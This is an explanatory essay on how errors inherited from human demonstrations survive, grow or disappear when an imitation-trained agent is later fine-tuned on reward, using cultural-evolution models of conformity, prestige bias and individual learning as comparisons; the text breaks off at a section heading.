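# How Agents Trained to Copy People Keep, Amplify or Lose Human Errors When Reward Training Follows

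## Training an agent first on human behavior and then on reward

Many artificial agents, including chatbots, game-playing programs and robot arms, learn in two stages. First the agent learns to predict what people did, such as the next word they wrote, the next move they played in a game or the next way they turned a steering wheel. Then it acts on its own and receives a numerical score for the results, and further training makes higher-scoring actions more likely. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) calls this sequence standard practice in fields from robotics to language.

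An agent that predicts people well will make many of the same mistakes they do. Reward training then removes some of these mistakes, leaves others in place, and makes a few more common than they were among the people the agent copied. Researchers who study cultural evolution, the spread of skills and beliefs through copying, ask a similar question about humans, and their models give some idea of what to expect from agents.

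### Copying

A *policy* is the rule by which an agent assigns probabilities to actions in each situation. For example, when a car approaches a stationary one, the driver's policy might give late braking a probability of 0.7 and early braking 0.3. A *demonstrator* is the person, or occasionally the program, whose recorded behavior the agent copies. *Behavioral cloning* means training a policy to predict demonstrators' actions.

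Training lowers a quantity called the loss. For a recorded situation $s$ in which the demonstrator took action $a$, the loss is

$$-\log \pi(a \mid s),$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy gives to that action. If the policy gave the demonstrated action a probability of 1, the loss is zero. At 0.7 it is 0.36, at 0.3 it is 1.20, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

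Suppose the recordings show late braking seven times in ten. A policy that gives late braking a probability of 0.7 then has an average loss of 0.61, compared with 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 0.76 for 0.9. The loss is lowest when the policy matches the recorded frequency. This stage produces the *pretrained policy*, or clone for short. In the simplest setting, where one can list every situation, the clone that Wagenmaker and colleagues analyze is exactly a table of such frequencies.

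Training an agent to copy people doesn't take into account whether the actions it copies are good ones. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) notes that human demonstrators are rarely optimal, and gives the example of a safety driver in an automated car who slams on the brakes just before a collision. An agent that copies this intervention learns to slam on the brakes, when it would have done better to avoid the situation.

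### Reward

*Reinforcement learning* needs no recordings. The agent acts, usually in a simulator, a reward function scores what happens, and the training algorithm raises the probability of actions that led to more reward. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars with a very simple reward: +1 for reaching the destination, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. This is an *environmental reward*, which depends on what happens in the task and not on anyone's opinion of it. Reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained policy is called *reward fine-tuning*.

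Suppose the late-braking clone then trains on that reward. If late braking ends in a collision one time in twenty and early braking never does, late braking gets an average reward of 0.9 and early braking gets 1. The clone still brakes early in three runs out of ten, so the algorithm can compare both kinds of result, and early braking should become more common.

How much more common it becomes depends partly on the *KL penalty*, which many developers add and which grows as the policy moves away from the pretrained policy. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler, the name of a measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, explains that the policy may improve its reward but is penalized for making likely what the clone treated as unlikely. In the braking example, raising the probability of early braking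 from 0.3 to 0.9 adds a penalty of 0.79 units. If the clone had braked early only one time in a hundred, the penalty for reaching 0.9 would be 3.8 units, and if it had never braked early, the penalty would be infinite. The developer decides how much each unit counts against the reward.

According to *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026), a language model under reward training often ends up producing incoherent text without some constraint of this kind, but with the penalty it may never reach the policy with the highest reward. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) cites recent methods that drop the penalty to allow larger changes and others that keep it for stability. The penalty protects copied errors, such as a driving agent's late braking, as well as copied skills, such as a language model's fluent grammar. However, Gao, Gautam and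 colleagues (2026) caution in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, that the penalty limits drift without guaranteeing that earlier abilities survive.

### Why developers copy first

Even if reward can correct copied mistakes, copying people first is useful because an agent that starts from random actions often earns no reward at all. In the video game Minecraft, for instance, getting valuable items takes long chains of actions that random play almost never completes.

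In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) gave a small language model a star-shaped network with ten branches, each ten points long, and asked for the path from the center to a named tip. The model never found a correct path, so every attempt scored zero, and identical scores give the algorithm no direction in which to change the policy. Four training methods ended with no successes, including three designed to get more out of scarce rewards. All four worked on a network with three branches of three points, where the model started at about 20 percent success.

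*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a larger case, a 14-billion-parameter model trained to fix bugs in real software. At the end of one stable training run, only about 5 percent of attempts passed any test, and the model had gained no new ability to fix bugs.

Copying is not the only way past this obstacle. Prakash and Buvanesh deliberately ruled it out and got the model to solve the hard network by mixing in easier networks of five branches with five points each. The type of easier network mattered. When they mixed in networks with only two branches, the model often explored only two branches of the hard network before answering.

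Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026), in *KlaskTron-IL*, tested the usual reasoning directly in a simulation of Klask, a tabletop game in which a player can lose by steering a peg into the player's own goal. They crossed two starting points, random and cloned, with two rewards, one for goals only and one that also gave frequent small amounts for things like touching the ball. Under the goals-only reward, agents with a random start ended 34 percent of episodes in their own goal, against 13 percent for agents with a cloned start. Under the frequent reward, the figures were 5 and 7 percent, a difference well within the noise. The first result is less certain because each condition had only five training runs, and two of the five random-start runs produced most of the own goals. It is also unclear from the paper whether the cloned agents were trained on human or program play. Still, the pattern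 fits the idea that copying substitutes for reward the agent cannot yet earn.

In such cases, the clone supplies *coverage*, meaning that it gives a good action enough probability for reward training to find it. Cloning from few recordings can fail to do this. If drivers brake early three times in ten, about one in six sets of five recordings will contain no early braking, and a clone that fits such a set exactly will never brake early. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that in some tasks, a clone with too few demonstrations has at least an even chance of leaving out actions it would need to match its demonstrator, and no number of trial runs with the clone is certain to reveal the best policy. A better reward can help. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) argues that a sufficiently frequent and correct reward can teach a model behavior that it was very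 unlikely to produce before.

### What counts as an inherited error

An *inherited error* is a copied behavior that leads to worse task performance than an available alternative. For example, late braking is an inherited error if the driver could have braked earlier and crashed less often.

Under this definition, whether a human behavior is an error depends on the task. Cars that Cornelisse and colleagues trained on reward alone completed their trips in 38 time steps on average, while cars that a KL penalty kept close to human driving took 64. The training method favored early arrival because it discounted later rewards, whereas a human driver mostly wants to arrive in reasonable time.

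Some copied behavior doesn't affect performance. For example, a demonstrator may drift a few centimeters left of the lane's center on empty roads, and the clone will do the same. If this habit remains after fine-tuning, that doesn't mean the reward training failed, because the reward didn't penalize the habit.

A *convention* is a habit, such as driving on the right, that is useful because others share it, though another habit would have worked as well. Cornelisse and colleagues point out that an agent rewarded only for arriving safely may end up driving backward, sideways or in the oncoming lane. Their cars trained only on reward had practiced against copies of themselves, and they hit one another in only about 1 percent of runs. Among replayed recordings of human drivers, they caused collisions in 2.1 percent of runs, and a penalty based on three hours of human driving reduced that to 0.6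 percent. Part of this improvement probably comes from slower, more cautious driving rather than from conventions. But the result does mean that an agent can lose a human habit and become worse at driving among humans.

A clone can also make errors that no demonstrator made. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a cloned driver whose camera view includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever someone presses the brake. In the recordings, the light and the braking go together almost perfectly, so the clone learns to brake when the light is on. Its loss on the recordings is low, but on the road it fails to brake because nobody presses the brake first to turn on the light. The paper also reproduces earlier results from a driving simulator, in which a clone that could see the car's past path predicted the demonstrated actions better than one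 that could not, but had nearly twice as many collisions.

The same contrast appears in language models. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) uses the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that is likely in the text a model learned from, such as the claim that cracking one's knuckles leads to arthritis. It contrasts this with the early model GPT-3's answer of 14812 for 1241 × 123 (the correct answer is 152,643), which the model gave because it had learned multiplication badly, not because it had been taught that answer.

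The distinction can be tested, because a learner that fits its data better should make fewer blunders of its own and more of the mistakes that people make. Consistent with this, Lin and colleagues found that the largest models of that time were generally the least truthful on questions the researchers had written to invite common misconceptions. But the test is imperfect, because a small slip can carry a clone into situations that its demonstrators never met, where it has nothing to copy, and more data from the same demonstrators may not fix this. In Sohm and colleagues' experiments, clones of a program that played Klask got better at predicting its moves as the data grew roughly sixtyfold, but the gap between their play and the program's did not change. A clone of human players drifted to the walls of the board, where the humans had not gone.

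### Three outcomes and three comparisons

*Retention* means an inherited error is still present after fine-tuning. If the clone brakes late in 70 percent of runs and the fine-tuned agent in 40 percent, training has reduced the error but the agent retains it. If the rate falls to practically zero, training has removed it. *Amplification* means the error is more frequent in the trained agent than in its demonstrators or in the pretrained policy, and the result can depend on which one is the baseline. Suppose drivers brake late 60 percent of the time, the clone 80 percent and the fine-tuned agent 70 percent. The error is amplified relative to the drivers but not relative to the clone, because copying increased it and reward training then reduced it.

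Comparing the clone with its demonstrators establishes whether an error came from people and whether copying changed its frequency. Both must be compared in the same situations, because a clone that departs from the demonstrated behavior faces choices the demonstrators never had to make. The comparison can't be used to predict how reward training will affect the error.

Comparing the clone with the fine-tuned agent can show that something changed during fine-tuning, but not that the content of the reward caused the change. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty reward signals, describes an experiment in which researchers trained the language model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards. Its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose by 21.4 points, against 29.1 points with correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse. The explanation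 is disputed. The test problems may have been in the model's earlier training data, or a side effect of the algorithm may have strengthened behavior the model already had. Before crediting the reward with removing or amplifying an error, it is therefore worth running the same training with a random reward as a control. Comparing the clone with the fine-tuned agent also does not show why an error survives. The reward may not depend on the error, the KL penalty may be too strong, the clone may never try the alternative, or the training may have been too short.

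The remaining comparison sets the fine-tuned agent beside one trained without human data. If the second agent lacks the error and performs better for it, the error was avoidable, and human data becomes a plausible source. An overall score will not settle the matter, since human data brings benefits along with errors, and an agent trained without it has faults of its own. Of the collisions that Cornelisse and colleagues' reward-only cars caused, 23.3 percent exceeded 15 miles per hour, the level above which serious injury becomes much more likely; for the cars held near human driving the share was 2.0 percent. One has to count the particular error in both agents. (Both kinds of car in that study began from random policies, with the clone serving only as the reference for the penalty, so the study isolates the effect of the penalty and not that of a cloned start. The penalized cars far outperformed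 the clones they were held to, which suggests that reward corrected some of the clones' faults.)

Agents described as trained "without human data" usually still depend on some human input. *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi EV, presents a driving policy that started from random values, with no imitation, and scored higher than replayed human driving on three sets of test scenes. But its training scenes and destinations came from recorded human drives, and engineers chose a reward that includes comfort and compliance with traffic rules. On tasks where an agent that starts from random values never earns any reward, there may be no agent trained without imitation to compare with one that first copied people.

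## Why people keep harmful practices they have copied

People learn much of what they do by copying others, and some of what they copy harms them. *From Traditional Medicine to Witchcraft* (Tanaka, Kendal and Laland, 2009) reports that Malaysian authorities received nearly 25,000 applications to register traditional medicines and rejected 37.3 percent of them because the remedies were unsafe or did not work. People had apparently kept using these remedies, though one might expect them to have stopped well before officials reviewed them.

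Copying alone doesn't explain why people keep harmful practices. Suppose each member of a new generation copies one randomly chosen adult. If 30 percent of the adults use a harmful remedy, about 30 percent of the new generation will use it too. Henrich (2001), in *Cultural Transmission and the Diffusion of Innovations*, calls this *unbiased transmission* because it reproduces the existing mix of behavior, just as an agent trained to copy people does when it matches the frequencies in its recordings. A harmful practice has no tendency to spread this way, and if people notice the harm even occasionally, it should slowly disappear. Models of cultural evolution therefore add other influences, such as a preference for copying the majority or admired people.

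### Following the majority

*Conformist transmission* means that learners adopt the majority behavior with a probability higher than its frequency. The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson published the standard model in 1985. In a population with two practices, A and B, a share $p$ of the members use A. Each learner watches three randomly chosen people. If all three do the same thing, the learner does it too. If two use A and one uses B, an unbiased learner would adopt A with probability 2/3, but a conformist learner adopts it with probability 2/3 + D/3. If only one of the three uses A, the conformist's probability of adopting it is 1/3 − D/3. Averaging over all the groups of three that a learner might meet gives the share of A in the next generation, $p'$:

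$$p' = p + D\,p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

$D$ is the strength of conformity, from 0 (unbiased transmission) to 1 (learners always follow the majority of the three people they watch). The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when the population is evenly split and zero when everyone agrees, because conformity has an effect only when learners see people disagree. The last factor, $2p-1$, is A's lead over B. It is positive when A is the majority practice, so A gains, and negative when A is the minority practice, so A loses.

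With $D = 0.4$, a learner who sees two people out of three using A adopts it 80 percent of the time instead of 67. If 60 percent of the population use A, 61.9 percent of the next generation will. This small increase builds on itself, and after ten generations A's share passes 90 percent.

Conformity here means adopting the majority's practice with a probability higher than its share of the population, which is stricter than the everyday sense of joining a majority. *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* explains why the difference matters. If 60 percent of people use A and learners adopt it with probability 0.6, its share stays at 60 percent forever. If the probability is even slightly higher, A eventually takes over. The article uses another formula for conformity, in which a barely conformist learner adopts a 60 percent practice with a probability of about 61 percent, which is enough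 for the practice to take over.

A practice may not need a majority to take over. According to *Polychotomous traits and evolution under conformity*, when there are more than two practices and learners each watch three people, the one that was most common at the start displaces the others. A practice that began with 40 percent of people could therefore replace two that began with 30 percent each.

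Following the majority has a less obvious meaning when behavior varies along a scale, such as how much salt to put in a dish. In older models, conformists move toward the average. *Conformity to popular, not average, opinions* (Denton, Feldman and Johannemann, 2026) defines conformity as a preference for clusters of common behavior, and its model fits data on human decisions better under many conditions. If half of a population sits at each end of the scale, a learner who averages ends up in the middle, where there is nobody to copy, while a learner who looks for clusters joins one end.

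None of these models takes into account whether a practice is any good. To include this, suppose that A is harmful, that B is better, and that learners have some ability to tell. Let $s$ be the strength of the resulting pull toward B. In each generation A loses a share $s\,p(1-p)$, and its total change is

$$\Delta p = p(1-p)\,[D(2p-1) - s].$$

The harmful practice spreads only if the term in square brackets is positive, which means that its share must be above

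$$p = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{s}{2D}.$$

If $D = 0.4$ and $s = 0.1$ (values chosen for easy arithmetic, not measured in any population), the threshold is 0.5 + 0.1/0.8 = 0.625. If 60 percent of the population use the harmful practice, 59.5 percent of the next generation will, and it will eventually die out. If 70 percent use it, 71.3 percent of the next generation will, and it will eventually take over. Learners in both populations have the same abilities and choose between the same two practices, so the outcomes differ only because of how common the harmful practice was at the start. Once it is nearly universal, someone who discovers the better practice will win few followers, because almost every learner sees a majority using the harmful one.

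A stronger pull raises the threshold, to 75 percent when $s = 0.2$. Once $s$ is as large as $D$, the harmful practice declines from any starting point. A recent article, *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors*, criticizes the idea that conformity preserves traditions. It cites theoretical work in which cognitive biases, which make some practices more appealing than others, greatly weaken this effect. Such biases act much like $s$ in the formula. The article's own models predict that norm reinforcement, roughly the pressure people put on one another to keep to local norms, does more than conformity to keep groups different. If this criticism is right, conformity protects a harmful practice mainly where the practice's disadvantage is small or hard to see.

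Conformity also can't explain how a harmful practice first became common. The practice may have been the better one until circumstances changed, or it may have spread for another reason, such as its use by a few admired people.

### Copying the admired

It is often hard to tell who is good at something. A skilled hunter may come home with nothing because the animals were elsewhere that day, so it can take many hunts to separate skill from luck. The anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White proposed in *The evolution of prestige* (2001) that people handle this problem by watching whom others defer to. Learners who have found a skilled person offer respect and favors in exchange for that person's company. A newcomer can start by copying the people who receive this deference, without having to judge anyone's skill. Henrich and Gil-White distinguish *prestige*, which others grant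 freely, from dominance, which depends on force or threats. *Prestige-biased transmission* is the preference for copying people whom others defer to, regardless of which behavior is copied.

This shortcut saves effort because the newcomer relies on judgments that other people have already made. But the newcomer defers to a person as a whole, and usually can't tell which of that person's habits led to success. A beginner may buy the tennis racket that a champion uses, or learn a famous Go player's openings, though both players would have won with other rackets or openings. Respect can also carry over from one skill to another. Egozi and Ram (2024), in *Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics*, mention earlier work suggesting that people may choose a great fisherman to teach them to grow yams. If his way of growing yams is poor, it will spread along with his way of fishing.

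Copying can also make one teacher more prestigious than another when both are equally skilled. In Egozi and Ram's model, learners choose teachers one after another, based on how successful each teacher seems and how many followers each already has. Suppose two equally skilled teachers each have a weight of 1 for skill, plus 1 for every follower, and learners choose between them in proportion to these weights. The first learner is equally likely to choose either. The second chooses the same teacher with probability 2/3, and if so, the third does too with probability 3/4. After 100 learners, a split of 95 to 5 is as likely as a split of 50 to 50. If earlier followers had no effect, splits much more lopsided than 60 to 40 would be rare.

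When learners copy prestigious teachers, a harmful habit that one of two teachers has may reach almost everyone or almost no one, depending on the first few choices of teacher. Egozi and Ram show mathematically that copying successful people acts like natural selection, steadily favoring better practices, while copying prestigious people acts like genetic drift, the random change in gene frequencies that is strongest in small populations. Prestige also makes the change faster. Unlike conformity, it does not favor common practices, so a rare practice can spread as well as any other if a prestigious person has it.

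In models of copying, how firmly a practice takes hold can depend on whether prestige is fixed in advance or earned by being copied. Nakata, Masumi and Toya (2024), in *Formalising prestige bias*, simulated 100 individuals with two equally good practices. In one version, ten individuals permanently had ten times as much prestige as the rest, as people with an impressive title might. In the other, everyone began equal and gained prestige each time someone copied them. Individuals also occasionally switched practices at random. When these switches were very rare, one practice took over in both versions. When they were twenty times as common, neither practice prevailed for long with fixed prestige. With earned prestige, one practice usually prevailed, but the other could suddenly replace it, sometimes with more than 80 percent of the population changing in a single step.

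In Nakata and colleagues' simulation, earned prestige became so concentrated that almost the whole population copied the same individual, so a random switch by that individual could change nearly everyone's behavior. They admit that this is unrealistic, and they suspect that the effect depends on how unequal prestige is, not on whether it changes over time. Still, the result suggests that a conformist population is hard to move from a harmful practice, while a population that copies a few prestigious individuals may pick one up quickly and drop it just as quickly.

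Whether prestige spreads good or bad practices over the long run depends on how closely it matches real success. Nakata and colleagues describe an earlier model by Yasuo Ihara in which people gain status through behavior that leaves them with fewer children, and the behavior spreads anyway because others copy those with high status. It is less clear how often prestige and skill diverge in real societies. *Prestige-biased social learning* (Jiménez and Mesoudi, 2019) reviews the evidence, including a study in which researchers asked villagers among the Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon to name the important men in the village and say why they were important. Official positions accounted for 72 percent of the nominations and knowledge for 2.5 percent, and nominations for personal qualities were not significantly linked to knowledge of medicinal plants. However, the villagers may not have admired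 all the men they called important. The researchers also counted the most common answer about each plant as correct, although it may have been wrong.

Other studies fit the theory better. Among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, men with better reputations as hunters had better aim, could pull a stronger bow and knew more about animal calls, though their eyesight was no sharper. A second study of the Tsimane found a strong link between hunting ability and respect. But hunting had lost much of its importance in that village, and influence at community meetings was associated with education and fluency in Spanish instead. So people may keep respecting a skill after it has become less useful. Jiménez and Mesoudi conclude that it is hard to say convincingly whether prestigious people are more skilled, partly because several studies measured only neighbors' opinions of people's skill.

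### Copying first and testing afterwards

People don't just copy. They also find out for themselves what works, and Boyd and Richerson's name for copying followed by individual trial and error is *guided variation*. Henrich illustrates it with a farmer who grows one variety of wheat, A, and plants a small patch of another, B. The patch gives a single measurement, $X$, of how much more B yields than A. Because one harvest is unreliable evidence, the model draws $X$ from a bell-shaped distribution whose mean, $\mu$, is the true average advantage of B, in units in which the standard deviation is 1. The farmer switches to B if $X$ is above some threshold $d$, chooses A if $X$ is below $-d$, and otherwise stays with the variety he or she copied. If $q$ is the share of farmers who grow B, the share in the next generation is

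$$q' = P_1 + Lq,$$

where $P_1$ is the probability that the evidence clearly favors B and $L$ is the probability that it is inconclusive.

Suppose B is better by half a standard deviation ($\mu = 0.5$) and farmers switch when they observe a difference of at least one standard deviation ($d = 1$). Then 31 percent of trials clearly favor B, 7 percent wrongly favor A, and the rest are inconclusive. If nobody grows B at the start, 31 percent do after one generation and 50 percent after two, but the share levels off at 82 percent. The other 18 percent grow A because they, or someone earlier in the chain of copying, had a misleading harvest. If B is better by only a tenth of a standard deviation, the share levels off at 58 percent. Farmers can reduce such mistakes by requiring a larger difference before they switch, but then change is slower. With $\mu = 0.5$ and $d = 2$, B eventually reaches 92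 percent, but only 7 percent adopt it in the first generation.

Under guided variation, the better practice spreads from the first generation, however rare it is, because each farmer tests it regardless of what the neighbors grow. It doesn't have to pass a threshold first, as it does under conformity. A harmful practice persists only to the extent that the evidence against it is weak.

Henrich doubts that people mostly choose practices by their results. In a model where they do, a new practice spreads fastest at the start and then slows down. Adoption of real innovations usually starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, forming an S when graphed over time. Henrich finds this shape across a literature of more than 3,000 studies, including hybrid corn in Iowa, and shows that it arises when people prefer to copy certain practices or certain people. The argument assumes that everyone receives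 evidence about the new practice in every round, even when nobody nearby has tried it, which seems too strong. If news of an innovation takes time to travel, or its price falls over the years, adoption may follow an S even among people who decide entirely on results.

Testing things for oneself also takes effort, which people can avoid by copying someone who has already done it. In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers showed that this saving can leave the population as a whole no better off. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the right behavior has a benefit of 1 and an outdated one 0. Individual learners always find the right behavior, but the effort reduces their net benefit to 0.7. Copying takes no effort, but there is a 0.1 probability that conditions change between generations and make all old behavior wrong. While copiers are rare, nearly everyone they copy is up to date, and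 their average benefit is about 0.9. They therefore multiply, and increasingly they copy other copiers, whose information may be several generations old. Their share of the population stops growing when their average benefit falls to 0.7. By then 74 percent of the population are copiers, 22 percent of the population do something outdated, and the average net benefit is the same as if nobody had copied.

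Researchers call this *Rogers's paradox* because it seems to conflict with the idea that culture made humans so successful. Deffner and McElreath (2022) remark in *When does selection favor learning from the old?* that it isn't really a paradox. They added age groups to the model, and copying still didn't raise the average payoff. Copying did become more useful when the right behavior helped people survive, because the old people left to copy were then more often right. In those simulations 98 percent of the population became copiers, compared with 38 percent when the right behavior affected only the number of children. The population with more copiers eventually did better, but it took longer to recover after conditions changed because so few of its members were testing behaviors for themselves.

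Copying can leave a population worse off than in Rogers's model. Rendell, Fogarty and Laland (2009), in *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved*, modeled individuals on a grid who could copy only their neighbors. They found that copying can spread even while it pushes the average payoff below that of a population that never copies.

One solution is for the same person to do both kinds of learning. Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical social learning*, studied critical learners, who copy first and learn individually only if the result disappoints them. In the illustration above, these learners would copy the right behavior nine times in ten and lose 0.3 to individual learning the other time, for an average payoff of 0.97. Enquist and colleagues proved that this strategy always does better than pure copying and typically better than pure individual learning. Once it is common,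 no other strategy in their model can displace it unless copying is very inaccurate, conditions change very often, or copying reduces payoffs much more than individual learning does. *Rogers' paradox*, a tutorial with simulation code, reaches a similar result for 1,000 individuals in an environment that changes every five generations on average. Critical learners took over almost completely and did better than a population of individual learners.

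Critical social learning is the closest human counterpart to behavioral cloning followed by reward fine-tuning, since both start with copying and then use results to correct the copied behavior. One difference is that a critical learner stops looking for alternatives once a result is satisfactory, whereas reward training keeps comparing actions even when all of them do fairly well.

The strategy works only if people can tell that a copied behavior has failed. In the tutorial's simulation they always can, because the program compares each copied behavior directly with the correct one. If people in the earlier illustration noticed a failure only half the time, an average of 9 percent of them would do the wrong thing, and the average payoff would fall from 0.97 to 0.88. If they noticed one failure in ten, 47 percent would do the wrong thing, and the payoff would be 0.51, below the 0.7 they would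 earn by never copying. People can easily miss harm that takes years to appear or has many other possible causes. They can also keep a practice because it is good enough, as when a farmer who is content with the old wheat sees no reason to plant a patch of anything else.

Rejecting a disappointing copied behavior doesn't guarantee finding a better one. In Rendell and colleagues' simulations, individual learning sometimes failed, and a critical learner had to keep whatever it learned alone after rejecting what it had copied, even if the new behavior was worse. Under some conditions, random copying outperformed both critical learning and the reverse strategy of trying alone first and copying only after failure.

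### Why useless remedies spread

In the models so far, evidence about results always counts against a bad practice. Tanaka and colleagues describe how a remedy can spread because it doesn't work. When a sick person uses a remedy, other sick people see it and some take it up. Observers don't judge whether it works. Tanaka and colleagues consider this realistic, because to judge, an observer would have to know whether the other person has the same illness and would have recovered anyway. The user does judge the remedy, and abandons it sooner if recovery is slow.

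In the simplest version, people fall ill once and use the remedy only while they are ill. The average number of people who take it up from one user is then

$$\frac{c}{r + a},$$

where $c$ is the number of converts per year of use, $r$ is the rate of recovery and $a$ is the rate at which users give up the remedy. (The full formula also includes death rates, which are small.) A remedy spreads if this number is above 1. The table takes two values from Tanaka and colleagues, 12 converts a year and an untreated illness that lasts two months on average, which means a recovery rate of 6 a year. The other numbers are made up for illustration.

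| Effect of the remedy | Recovery rate per year | Abandonment rate per year | Converts per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents recovery | 0 | 40 | 0.30 |
| Halves the recovery rate | 3 | 4 | 1.71 |
| None | 6 | 2 | 1.50 |
| Doubles the recovery rate | 12 | 0.5 | 0.96 |

The effective remedy dies out, even though users give up the useless one four times as readily, because people who take the effective remedy get well and stop showing it to others. The remedy that delays recovery spreads most, and only one so bad that users drop it within days spreads less than the effective one. Tanaka and colleagues found the same hump-shaped pattern across a wide range of values. Harmful remedies spread most when users rarely gave them up, as might happen if a remedy was customary or took a lot of effort to learn.

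Effective remedies spread more than ineffective ones if people keep demonstrating them after they recover and these healthy users convert enough others, because a quick recovery then no longer cuts the demonstration short. Effective remedies usually also spread more when the illness keeps coming back, because each relapse gives others another chance to see a satisfied user take the remedy. Tanaka and colleagues therefore predict that remedies people use only when sick will generally be less effective than those they also use when well. They did not test this against data, and the Malaysian figures show only that many poor remedies are in circulation, not that they spread in this way.

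Learners in the remedies model have no preference for the majority or for prestigious people. They copy each remedy in proportion to how often they see it, and they see failing remedies more often. *Examining the Possibility of Maladaptive Cultural Evolution through Oblique Transmission* (Sano and Takezawa, 2025) simulated children who could copy adults other than their parents. Copying other adults did not by itself spread harmful behavior when the children did it as often as evolution in the simulation favored. Harmful behavior did spread when the simulation made it more likely to be imitated. The remedies model offers one reason why harmful behavior might be more likely to be imitated outside a simulation. The same reasoning applies to any learner that copies behavior in proportion to how long it is on display, including a clone trained on recordings in which people spend a long time on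 a method that works badly.

### How far people really follow majorities and prestige

Conformity in the strict sense is hard to detect, because a person who copies at random will also usually end up with the majority. *Conformists and Mavericks* (2008) argued that existing experiments had not separated conformity from random copying. To separate them, researchers have to vary how common a behavior is and check whether people adopt it more often than its frequency would predict.

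The experiment in *Evidence for Weak or Linear Conformity but Not for Hyper-Conformity* tested for conformist transmission at a zoo. Researchers invited visitors to answer questions on a card, by writing or drawing, and varied the proportion of written cards on display. Visitors wrote more when they saw more writing, but the relationship was roughly linear, with no sign of the exaggerated response that conformist transmission requires, which the article calls "hyper-conformity." The choice between writing and drawing matters little, so people may behave differently when a mistake has serious consequences.

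The same article points out that a population can become more uniform without conformist transmission. Visitors slightly preferred writing to drawing. The researchers calculate that if each session's display came from the previous session's cards, writing would rise to about 80 percent even from a start with only drawings. A small preference can therefore make a practice common through repeated copying, and this could also happen with a harmful practice that people find appealing. However, *Frequency of Behavior Witnessed and Conformity in an Everyday Social Context* notes that only the exaggerated kind of conformity automatically keeps behavior uniform within groups and different between them.

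Laboratory experiments give more support to the theory. Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024), in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, reviewed two decades of them and report that participants disproportionately copy the most common behavior, though not all do, and they copy it less than would have earned them the most. Participants conformed mainly after moving to a new group whose members already knew what worked there. They conformed less when conditions had just changed for everyone and the majority was likely to be out of date. In the threshold formula, $D$ therefore seems to fall when conformity would do the most to protect an outdated practice. Nakata and colleagues also cite an experiment in which participants who could see both which behavior was common and who was successful often preferred to copy the successful.

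In the experiments that Derex and colleagues reviewed, participants were also selective about prestige, following it only when it reliably indicated success and they couldn't see directly how well others had done. They preferred teachers who had earned their prestige at the same kind of task. This selectivity should limit how far prestige spreads bad habits. But the experimenters decided how well prestige tracked success and which information participants could see. A villager choosing a healer may have no way to check whether the healer's reputation is deserved. In several of the field studies that Jiménez and Mesoudi reviewed, the researchers couldn't check whether people's prestige was deserved either.

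## When reward training should remove a copied error, and when it should not

The models of human copying partly apply to agents that copy people and then train on reward. The formulas differ somewhat, but they give fairly definite predictions about which errors should survive.

Exact cloning is unbiased transmission, meaning that the agent makes each error as often as the people it copies. The error can then become more or less common through reward training or through the setting developers use to sample actions from the policy.

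### Temperature as conformity

A setting called *temperature*, $T$, controls how random a policy's choices are. The program raises the probability of each action to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the program squares them, so the driving clone's 0.7 for late braking and 0.3 for early braking become 0.49 and 0.09, which rescale to 0.84 and 0.16. At a temperature of 0, the limiting case, the agent always takes the most likely action.

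Any temperature below 1 is therefore conformist in the strict sense, because the agent chooses the majority action more often than the demonstrators did. The effect can be stronger than in the standard model, where learners watch three people and even those who always follow the majority of the three would raise a 70 percent practice only to 78 percent. The most common action doesn't need a majority to become more likely. If three actions have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, a temperature of 0.5 raises the first to 0.47.

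Bentley, Vidiella and colleagues (2026), in *Human–LLM Collaboration Is Transforming Complexity Metrics in Scientific Texts*, compare temperature with a general model of cultural choice, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to

$$p^J e^{\beta U}.$$

Here $p$ is the option's popularity, $J$ is how strongly people follow popularity, $U$ is the option's usefulness and $\beta$ is how clearly people can see that usefulness. Bentley and colleagues caution that temperature $T$ acts on the scores a language model computes for each word, not directly on how common the word is. This difference disappears for an exact clone, because its scores are the logarithms of the demonstrators' frequencies, so $J = 1/T$. A real language model estimates those frequencies imperfectly, so $J$ is only approximately $1/T$.

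A low temperature can remove errors that differ between demonstrators and strengthen errors they share. Suppose that in some chess position 40 percent of players find the good move, and the other 60 percent are split evenly among six different mistakes. The clone plays the good move 73 percent of the time at a temperature of 0.5, and always at 0. If the 60 percent all make the same mistake instead, the clone makes that mistake 69 percent of the time at a temperature of 0.5, and always at 0.

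Maia, a set of chess programs cloned from online players, with a separate program for each range of ratings, provides some evidence for this. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports that the weakest Maia programs appear to play better at low temperature than the people they copied, because individual players' mistakes average away. But the programs improve much less from one range to the next than the players do. The clone of players rated 1900 to 1999 appears to be weaker than those players even at low temperature, except in very fast games, where people have little time to plan. So a low temperature probably helps where the clone's most probable move is already sound, but does not make the clone calculate ahead as strong players do.

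### What a penalized policy settles on

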